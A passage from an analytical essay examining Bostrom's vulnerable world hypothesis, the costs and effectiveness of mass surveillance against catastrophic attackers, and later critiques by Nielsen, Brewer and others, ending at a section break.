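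This record is a poor guide to attackers who could kill millions, partly because researchers can count the plots that surveillance uncovered but not those that people abandoned for fear of being caught. Osama bin Laden lived without a telephone or internet connection and sent messages by courier, which must have made al-Qaeda slower and harder to run. Counts of uncovered plots, such as New America's, leave out such benefits. But an agency could claim unseen deterrence for any programme, however useless. The National Research Council imagined a metal detector that buzzed at random and might still frighten people off. Deterrence is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the poor results, but it can't substitute for evidence of good ones.

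The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on the size of the harm. In the original example, investigators have to check about a thousand innocent people for each plotter they find. At $10,000 a check, that comes to $10 million, which might be too much to spend on preventing an act of vandalism but would be trivial for preventing a plague. A larger harm justifies more false alarms only if the checks are mild, such as interviews rather than imprisonment.

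A larger potential harm also makes missing a plotter much more serious. Two follow-up checks cut the number of innocent people under suspicion from 100,000 to 10, but they let 19 more of the 100 plotters go. If each of those 19 could end civilization, the authorities could hardly drop anyone after a reassuring interview. They would lose their best remedy for false alarms and have to keep many innocent people under investigation for longer.

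Computers can now read messages and summarize what people are discussing, whereas systems in 2008 mostly matched keywords and traced contacts. This should reduce false alarms and make follow-up cheaper, but it also makes everybody's data easier to analyse, as the advocacy groups warned in their letter. Better software still does not provide examples of people who have tried to build a world-ending weapon, and without those examples nobody can measure how many such people a system would miss. The National Research Council noted that even a test against past terrorists cannot account for an unprecedented attack.

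The NSA's programmes also searched communications, and a lone attacker may never tell anyone what he is doing. Universal monitoring of physical acts, which Bostrom later imagined, might catch him at work, but it would require far more intrusion than anything the NSA did. The failure of telephone records is little evidence about whether such monitoring would work. A more limited possibility follows from the committee's distinction between intent and capability. Officials can judge what people are able to do from their training and their purchases of suspicious materials, without reading anyone's messages. Judging intent involves looking at what people read and whom they know, which the committee called a step towards punishing thought.

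## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, 2018 to 2019

In 2018 Nick Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated a working paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on inventions that could make attackers far more destructive than any terrorist so far. The journal *Global Policy* published the final version in November 2019. In it, Bostrom called even the September 11 attacks "insignificantly small-scale" by his standards. He thought that debates about government surveillance had weighed privacy against ordinary terrorism and had left out the possibility that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy a city or worse, which he saw as a further reason for watching people.

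Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls stand for beneficial technologies, and grey balls for mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, most of them white and none black. Bostrom attributed this to luck rather than to care or wise policy. Inventors seldom know what a discovery will lead to, and they cannot uninvent it afterward.

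### Easy nukes

On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, and while walking he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

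In Bostrom's story, Szilard sees the danger and tries to stop other physicists from publishing. Few of them will listen unless he gives the reason, and giving it would spread the secret. With Albert Einstein's help, he persuades President Roosevelt, whose government bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. But the physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what could justify such a ban, and some work it out. One tells his colleagues to impress them. Another publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently.

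In Bostrom's scenario, after bombs have destroyed a few cities, governments try to remove the materials used to make them. They cannot do without metal, so they ban glass and seize batteries, but bits of glass are everywhere. The police raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials. Bostrom called this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society breaks into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to assemble another bomb. If the survivors rebuild, the danger returns as soon as they can make sheet glass and electricity.

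Physicists now know that nobody can make a bomb this way, but they could not have known it before doing the physics. When Bostrom discussed the idea at the TED conference in April 2019, TED's head, Chris Anderson, objected that if nuclear explosions were so easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. According to the transcript on Amara, a subtitling website, Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do deliberately but do not happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. His reply seems right, because the long survival of life is evidence only against disasters that could happen naturally.

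### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which he described by three features:

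- **Limited preventive policing.** States do not have surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to what Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

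Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. In 2019, 15% of the population was more than 1.1 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the people alive at the time. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15% or less, far short of the economic threshold.

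Humanity could recover from a disaster of this size, so devastation is a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe as Bostrom had defined it in 2002. He mentioned a version of the hypothesis for existential risk but did not use it, because he thought even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens the case for surveillance. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so it could be worse than some of the disasters that surveillance would prevent.

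Bostrom did not put a number on "extremely likely". His hypothesis is about what happens if the three features persist, and he did not say that civilization is doomed. Changing one of those features enough might save a vulnerable world, and most of the paper is about which one to change.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguished four types of vulnerability by how the devastation comes about.

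| Type | His example | Who causes the devastation, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups, because a few of them want to |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors, usually states, because they gain by using their weapons |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many ordinary people, because each gains by doing a little damage |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people, because a technology has a hidden danger |

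The "safe first strike" is a variation on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, so neither side could expect to gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have suffered fairly little damage in return. Each government would then have had to worry that the other was about to attack for that reason.

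In "worse global warming", the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three or four. No single driver or farmer does noticeable harm, and each has a small reason to keep emitting.

In the "strangelets" example, a physics experiment unexpectedly begins turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom pointed out that experts sometimes get such calculations wrong. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so, because physicists had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thought it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

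Type-1 vulnerabilities lead most directly to watching everyone. One exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if a single attack would be more destructive. Bostrom thought a technology that let five semi-skilled people make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year might not count, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, it would count, and civilization would probably last only a few more years. He noted that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

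In the "easy nukes" world, hundreds of people acting separately each destroy a city, and the combined damage destroys civilization. Bostrom reasoned, from something close to the law of large numbers, that a large enough population will include somebody willing to do almost anything, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what happens. After the first attack, everyone would also be familiar with the idea.

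He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the residual that no punishment could deter. That would have been at least 7,700 people in 2019. His closest evidence was the behaviour of hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom, but he conceded that far fewer people would use a nuclear bomb. His figure is a guess, and its accuracy matters more for bombs than for germs. If only one person in 100 million were willing, there would be 77 attackers. Even if each used a bomb to kill 10 million people, they would kill less than 15% of humanity, though the economic collapse might still be bad enough to count. Only one of the 77 would be needed if the weapon were a germ that could kill billions.

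### Eliminating the alternatives

Bostrom then looked for a way to protect a vulnerable world even from black balls nobody has foreseen. He considered restricting technology, changing people's motives, several narrower measures, preventive policing and global governance.

Bostrom thought it unrealistic to give up technological development altogether, because people almost everywhere would have to stop inventing things. If this succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He was much more favourable to giving up particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers. This could slightly lower the price of nuclear power, but it could also make the material for bombs cheaper to produce and the plants easier to hide.

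He also repeated his earlier proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This requires some ability to predict a ball's colour before it is drawn, so he amended the metaphor to give the balls textures that hint at their colour. Better timing could help a great deal where a defence is possible but would otherwise come late, though it would not be enough where attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

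Keeping dangerous knowledge secret fails for the reasons in the Szilard story. One is that a single person can reveal it. If 100 people know a secret and each independently has a 5% chance of deciding that the world would be better off knowing it, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Bostrom and two colleagues had earlier named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, although the Department of Energy had gone to court to prevent it. The writer, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy protected the people who built such weapons from criticism. Bostrom called censorship a stopgap at best, but he also noted that the evidence is biased, because historians will not know about a discovery that somebody has suppressed completely.

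Restricting materials works when a weapon needs something rare, such as enriched uranium, but not when the ingredients are in every home, like glass and batteries, or when too many industries need them. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police are certain to catch every attacker. Greater caution by one laboratory does not restrain the others.

This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's objections to each alternative are mostly convincing, but he set a very demanding standard, under which a measure fails if any imaginable technology could get past it. Surveillance alone fails by that standard too. He acknowledged that its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether anyone could tell them from lawful activity. If someone could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon,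 the police would have only that afternoon to notice. They would have far more time if the work took a team of five a year, but then screening staff and controlling equipment might work as well.

Bostrom concluded only that very effective policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He rejected the other measures mainly one at a time and did not ask how many vulnerabilities they could stabilize combined.

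### Why halving the number of attackers might barely help

Bostrom thought that persuading half the people who would destroy civilization not to do so would more plausibly reduce the risk by 5% or 10% than by half. He did not write out the calculation, which is short.

Let *A* be the number of people who would carry out an attack, and *N* the number of attacks it takes to devastate civilization. Civilization is devastated if *A* is at least *N*. Halving *A* therefore prevents devastation only if *N* lies between *A*/2 and *A*. If *N* is smaller, the remaining attackers are still enough, and if it is larger, there were too few attackers to begin with.

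Nobody knows *N*, because nobody knows what the technology will be. Bostrom proposed to treat each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, as about equally likely. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. That is a spread of about four orders of magnitude. On this assumption, *N* is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. A factor of two covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of one order of magnitude, so the chance that *N* falls in the range where halving helps is

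log₁₀ 2 / 4 ≈ 0.30 / 4 ≈ 7.5%

A spread of three orders of magnitude would give 10%, and a spread of six would give 5%, so Bostrom's range allows for much uncertainty about the spread.

The result is a drop in percentage points that depends on *A*, the number of willing attackers. If *N* could be anything from 1 to 10,000 and *A* is 10,000, devastation is certain, and halving *A* lowers the risk to 92.5%. If *A* is 100, halving it lowers the risk from 50% to 42.5%, a reduction of about a seventh. If *A* is 100,000, devastation is still certain after halving.

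The calculation also assumes that everyone willing to attack has the means and eventually does so. This is a poor description of the early years, though it may be fair once a weapon has spread to everyone. When only 10,000 people have the capability and the yearly risk is about 1%, halving each person's chance of attacking halves the risk. Bostrom made a similar concession. A new black ball might at first need special equipment, so for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory could use it. Closer screening of those people could then make a real difference, and the delay would give others time to prepare.

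He was also more hopeful about changing the motives of states. When only a handful of governments can start a catastrophic war, winning over two or three of them makes a large difference. A "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He was pessimistic again about Type-2b problems. He guessed that a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's people into an action that would be ruinous if that many took it. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, would prevent disaster only where the saving lay between 1% and 2%.

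### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what sufficiently strong preventive policing might look like, Bostrom described a system he called the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a single guard could see into every cell.

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where artificial intelligence classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the computers pass the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrests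 are rare and generally follow repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggested replacing some officers with a random panel of 100 citizens, who would see an anonymized version of the recording. If at least ten of them found it suspicious, the authorities would receive the full version. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that people might find other uses for such a system.

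Unlike the NSA's telephone programme, the system could catch an attacker who told nobody his plans. Encryption would not hide what he typed either. David Brin had made the same point about small cameras, though he would have kept homes private.

The computers would still have to recognize a dangerous act, which is easiest for familiar weapons and hardest for a newly discovered black ball. In the "easy nukes" scenario, somebody would have to program the system to look for a particular arrangement of glass and metal, and the officers who checked the alarms would have to know why it mattered. The authorities would face Szilard's problem of warning people without spreading the secret.

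### What it would cost

Bostrom expected the system to become affordable because cameras, data transmission, storage and computing were all getting cheaper. He wrote that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He did not explain why he chose $140. That is about 1.6 cents per hour of monitoring, which would have to cover equipment, computing and staff.

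Whether the total is below 1% of GDP depends on how one measures GDP. The world had about 7.6 billion people in 2018, so the system would have cost about $1.06 trillion. The World Economic Forum's *The $86 trillion world economy* (2019) uses World Bank data to put 2018 world output at $85.8 trillion at market exchange rates. On that measure the system would have cost 1.2% of GDP, so the claim is wrong.

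The claim is right at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives their output more weight. The World Bank estimates the world economy at $133 trillion for 2019 on this basis. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives both measures for several years.

| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, market exchange rates | $87.2 trillion | 1.2% |
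| 2018, purchasing power parity | $132.7 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market exchange rates (projected) | $126.3 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2026, purchasing power parity (projected) | $222.8 trillion | 0.5% |

The 2026 rows assume 8.3 billion people and an unchanged price of $140. By then the claim holds on both measures, partly because inflation has reduced the real value of $140. Market exchange rates are probably the better measure of hardware prices, since poor countries buy electronics at world prices. The officers' wages would vary more between countries.

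The average of $140 per person would be 14% of GDP in a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system. But the exact percentage matters less than Bostrom's general point that, at a price anywhere near $140, cost would not be what prevented governments from watching everyone. He thought the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, if it worked as advertised.

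### A hundred innocent people for each plotter

Bostrom imagined that people might come to accept such a system gradually, because each new form of monitoring was convenient or profitable. Alternatively, a series of terrible attacks might frighten governments into building it quickly.

Frightened governments might also try cruder measures. Bostrom mentioned locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicted that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio roughly matches the 1% threshold, since 99 out of every 100 people with exactly a 1% chance of being plotters would be innocent.

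Bostrom was predicting what a terrified public would support. He did not recommend it, and his notes mention milder policies, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment or making only people on a list wear tags. If one person in a million were a plotter, his ratio would mean about 770,000 innocent prisoners worldwide, compared with roughly 11 million people already in prison. But the ratio may be optimistic, because automatic screening for such rare people can easily flag a thousand innocents for each plotter before further checks.

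### One unwilling state

A pandemic can start in any country and kill people in all of them. Bostrom wrote that if a single person could start one that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance of its citizens or something equally effective. He compared any state that refused such measures, even an otherwise well-governed one that refused because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

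Voluntary agreement would be unlikely to achieve this. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of joining, the chance that all of them joined would be only about 14%. Somebody would therefore need the power to compel any country that refused. Bostrom preferred to speak of effective global governance, but he acknowledged that a single superpower would satisfy his argument if it were strong enough to impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. Some people would then live under surveillance that their own government had rejected.

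Surveillance at home does little to prevent conflicts between states. A government that can see everything inside its borders may still fear a surprise attack from outside, and a "safe first strike" would tempt it as much as before. Bostrom thought that stronger social control might even make such conflicts worse. The bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better monitoring might help states verify arms treaties, but he considered the opposite effect at least as plausible. States lack an institution that can order all sides to disarm and inspect them afterwards. The Baruch Plan tried to create something close to this in 1946.

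In the "worse global warming" scenario, governments would not need to watch individuals closely, because emissions build up slowly and polluters could face punishment afterwards. The difficulty would be getting enough countries to agree on the rules. Surveillance would also do little to prevent a Type-0 accident, since everyone involved would believe the experiment was safe.

### Why Bostrom thought waiting was risky

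Bostrom thought it unwise for governments to put off surveillance until a black ball appeared and count on building the system then.

Bostrom used the Cold War to support his argument for global governance. People knew for decades that a nuclear war might start at any time, even by accident. The superpowers could have scrapped most of their weapons, greatly reducing the risk and saving much of the more than $10 trillion that the weapons cost, but they managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom mentioned in a note that countries had cooperated to protect the ozone layer, but he did not think the world could rely on such successes.

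A policing system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build, but governments might have very little warning that they needed it. A leading biology laboratory might publish a paper, and within a week a blogger looking for readers might explain how anybody could use the result to kill millions. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond. Bostrom suggested that they might build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

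Bostrom accepted that this would mean building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could use to take total control. He hoped structured transparency, which would give officials only the information they were entitled to, might reduce that risk. He also argued that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

The timing argument is strongest if a black ball arrives suddenly and is easy to use from the first day. But Bostrom had already said that a new weapon might need specialist skills and equipment for several years. In that case governments could begin by monitoring the specialists and would have some time to decide whether to go further. If the warning were only a few hours, a system on standby probably would not help. Everyone in every country would already need to have a tag. Engineers would have to teach the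 software to recognize a method they had just heard of, and nobody would have tested the whole system on a real attack.

### A reason but not a verdict

Bostrom concluded that his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He listed some dangers that might outweigh it, including despots who could no longer be overthrown, majorities that persecute people with unusual beliefs, and a world government that could never be corrected. He said almost nothing about how serious these dangers are, because he thought people already knew them well, and he did not judge the overall balance.

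Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson noted in an early reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that Bostrom does not say our world is vulnerable. Asked at TED whether it is, Bostrom said it was "hard to say", and later in the conversation he called himself a "frightened optimist", according to Amara.

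Much of the press missed the distinction. Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but the article quoting him is titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Futurism's *Big Brother* describes him as seeming to prefer total surveillance to the end of civilization. A government that built the system would certainly restrict people's freedom, while the attack it was meant to stop might never come. That makes the decision harder than a simple choice between surveillance and the end of civilization, in which most people would probably agree with him.

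Bostrom wrote that the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This overstates the case for surveillance in particular. The hypothesis would be true even if the only black ball in the urn were a weapon that rewarded a first strike, and watching citizens would not help much against such a weapon. The case for surveillance depends on the probability that the world has a vulnerability that surveillance could protect against and less intrusive measures could not, which may be much lower than the probability that the hypothesis is true.

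Bostrom advised starting with narrower measures, most of them in biology. Governments could track important materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and require suppliers to know their customers. At TED he suggested that laboratories could send their designs to four or five places in the world that made DNA, instead of each owning a machine. He called such places "choke points" and thought that governments could tighten control over them if necessary. He warned that such targeted monitoring would protect against only some black balls, perhaps only for a time.

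## Whether the world is vulnerable and whether surveillance follows, 2019 to 2026

Bostrom left open whether the world is vulnerable and whether governments should respond by watching everyone. His critics have often answered these two questions together, but a person can expect cheap weapons of mass destruction and still think mass surveillance is a poor defence against them.

### Friendly worlds and recipes for ruin

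In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gave the name Friendly World Hypothesis to the opposing view that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen meant this only as a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, with a range of positions in between. Both hypotheses can be true, because Bostrom's threshold is much lower. For example, both would hold if some future weapon were almost certain to kill two billion people but very unlikely to end civilization.

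*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) made the disagreement more concrete by asking whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, but he offers this as an opinion and does not argue for it in detail.

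He suspects that people's answers depend largely on their training. Physicists and chemists know how simple rules can produce fire or a nuclear chain reaction, so they expect more surprises from nature than economists do. Their experience is some evidence, but scientists remember surprising effects that turned out to be real better than those that did not, such as cold fusion.

One of Nielsen's examples shows how a civilization could be in danger without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set whole deserts alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry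 works, the inhabitants are safe only because they don't know how to start such a fire, and they could not have learned of the danger from their history.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. Inventing a cheap technology that promptly destroyed everyone would be the nearest thing to a test, and even that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also concerns all possible future technologies and their combinations, which nobody could examine. He still thinks evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should make people cautious.

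Humanity's long safe record is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose that inventors have drawn *N* balls from Bostrom's urn, none of them black, and that each ball has the same chance *q* of being black. The chance of such a record is (1 − *q*)^*N*. If that chance were one half, the record would be unsurprising, yet the next *N* balls would have an even chance of including a black one. If the yearly number of inventions doubles every 20 years, inventors will draw those *N* balls in about 20 years. The record therefore cannot rule out even odds of a black ball within a generation. It is even less reassuring if later technologies tend to be more powerful, as Nielsen expects.

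Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on what else exists. A germ that would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if people could hardly defend against it, whatever else they had invented. A simple way to make a large black hole on Earth would be dominant, though he finds it implausible. He is more worried about self-copying machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The case for mass surveillance depends heavily on dominant recipes, because other inventions could make it possible to defend against the rest.

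### How many people would try

A recipe for ruin does harm only if somebody follows it. In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, argued that technology is increasing the number of people each killer can kill. In a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people send a fleet of tiny armed drones into New York. Torres calculated that the attack might kill a million people.

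That ratio describes what attackers could do but doesn't show how many people want to do it. In academic work, Torres has also asked who would destroy the world if they had the means. The candidates include believers in a cleansing apocalypse, radical environmentalists who want humanity gone, people who would end all life to end suffering, and killers with a grudge against everyone. People of each kind exist, but this list does not show how common they are, and most people who write that humanity should disappear never hurt anyone.

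Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group with both the desire to commit mass killing and the money to attempt it. Nielsen writes that it sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. However, its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that his followers would survive the coming war, so Aum fits only loosely into Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Aum had around 10,000 followers in Japan, but only a small inner group knew about the weapons. The leaders evidently did not trust the others with the secret, which suggests that willingness to commit mass murder was rare even within Aum. Its worst attack, on the Tokyo subway, killed fewer than 20 people.

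In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was much more skilled than Aum but much less ambitious, since some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin.

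To cause a catastrophe, a person or group would need both the skill and the wish to do it, so small differences in the estimates matter. The low end of Bostrom's guess is that no punishment could deter one person in a million. At that rate, the roughly 180,000 experienced geneticists whom Sotos counted would include 0.18 such people on average. Sotos used one in a million as a yearly rate of attempts, so the same geneticists would make 0.18 attempts a year, or about seven over a 40-year career, which is 40 times the first figure.

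Airline pilots offer a rough check on the yearly rate, because each could kill hundreds of people if willing to die too. Investigators have found or suspected that the pilot deliberately caused perhaps half a dozen airliner crashes since the early 1980s, including the Germanwings crash of 2015, which killed 150 people. If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over 40 years, or 8 million pilot-years, the rate was a little under one in a million a year. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate in the general population might be higher. But most of the pilots in these crashes probably wanted mainly to die themselves, and far fewer people would set out to kill millions. One in a million a year therefore seems more likely to be too high than too low, though it is not absurd.

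### How many would succeed

The most direct evidence on what untrained people can do in a laboratory comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Half of the participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

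The result counts against Joy's fear that "knowledge alone" would be enough. More than nine in ten participants failed, although they could look up anything on the internet. But a 5% success rate is less reassuring for a weapon that needs to work only once. Among a thousand equally capable attackers, about 50 would finish the same tasks, and determined people could practise for years. However, the tasks covered only part of what an attack would require.

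The trial provides little evidence about newer models or more skilled users. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. Its findings are compatible with the trial's, since people with money and training may benefit from advice that a novice cannot use.

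So far, the people who wanted to cause mass death have lacked the skill to do it, and very few people with that skill have wanted to. This is good evidence that nobody has a recipe for ruin now, but much weaker evidence about the future, because such a recipe would by definition remove the need for skill.

### Is surveillance the best remedy?

Even if somebody will discover such a recipe, the case for mass surveillance also requires that it be the best way to reduce the danger. Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed the costs and benefits and did not think worldwide real-time surveillance was a good idea as things stood. Brewer began with a favourable case, in which good people run an effective, global system that citizens have accepted democratically. Even then, people who know they are being watched may think less freely and avoid seeming odd. Brewer then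 dropped the favourable assumptions one at a time. If the system is not global, attackers can work in a country it does not cover. If it is less effective than people believe, they may neglect other precautions and suffer more when it fails.

Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability supplies part of the missing premise, because it implies that the masks, vaccines and shelters people have at the time are inadequate. In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel considered a world in which people could easily make nuclear weapons from household materials. He thought someone would very likely use them, and that catching people planning to do so would probably require very pervasive surveillance.

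Garfinkel seems right about household bombs, but he did not claim that any future technology would be like that. His example supports mass surveillance in the actual world only if the world is vulnerable, individuals can exploit the vulnerability, surveillance can stop them, and nothing milder would be enough. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all four being true would be 1/2⁴, or about 6%. These odds are invented, and a 6% chance is large when civilization is at stake. But with odds like these, someone could think the vulnerable world hypothesis as likely as not and still think that mass surveillance would probably be unnecessary.

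### Acts that look innocent until too late

In biology the police often could not tell an attacker's preparations from lawful activity. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may do much the same work until one of them misuses the result. FBI investigators later considered the long evenings Ivins had spent alone in a secure laboratory before the anthrax letters very important, but at the time he looked like a scientist working late. The FBI spent years investigating a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government settled his lawsuit for millions of dollars in 2008.

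A defender of surveillance can reply that an attacker has to take many steps and the police need to recognize only one. If they have a chance *d* of recognizing each of *k* steps, the chance that they miss all of them is (1 − *d*)^*k*. With ten steps and an even chance of recognizing each, they would miss 1 attempt in 1,024, which just meets the standard of stopping 999 of every 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the chances of missing the attacker at each step are independent, which they would not be if every step had the same innocent explanation. An officer who accepts once that somebody is making a vaccine will probably accept it ten times, so the overall chance of missing the attacker may stay close to one half.

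Governments could avoid judging intentions by requiring a licence for certain steps and a second person in the room. Doing such work alone would then be a violation whatever its purpose, just as any unauthorized uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. This is a good answer, but it supports targeted monitoring. It also works only where a dangerous method includes a step that ordinary people have no reason to take.

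### Insiders and governments

The people who run a surveillance system may themselves be dangerous. Ivins had a trusted position and helped the FBI to analyse the letters. A worldwide system would put many more people in such positions. If one officer could supervise 10,000 people, the world would need about 830,000 officers. If one person in a million were willing to destroy civilization, that would include roughly one officer. An attacker would also have a special reason to apply, because officers would need to know what dangerous preparations look like.

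Bostrom wanted others to supervise the officers, and managers could divide sensitive knowledge so that no officer held all of it. These measures would probably contain a lone officer, but they would offer less protection against the government that ran the system. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely, and its security police helped keep its biological weapons programme secret. A world government might develop dangerous weapons to stay ahead of possible rebels, and forbid research into defences against those weapons.

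The reply is that there are few governments and their leaders usually want to survive, so deterrence works on them. It would not work on the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But deterrence does not prevent accidents like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and a world government would have no rival to deter it.

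Bostrom also wrote that effective global governance would make one problem trivial, because it could forbid all states to use the dangerous technology. Critics object that governments often fail to use the power they have. Many subsidize fossil fuels, for example, although nobody outside forces them to. Bostrom can fairly answer that such a government would not be effective. That answer defends his claim but does not address the hard problem of how to obtain an effective government.

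### Liberty as a source of protection

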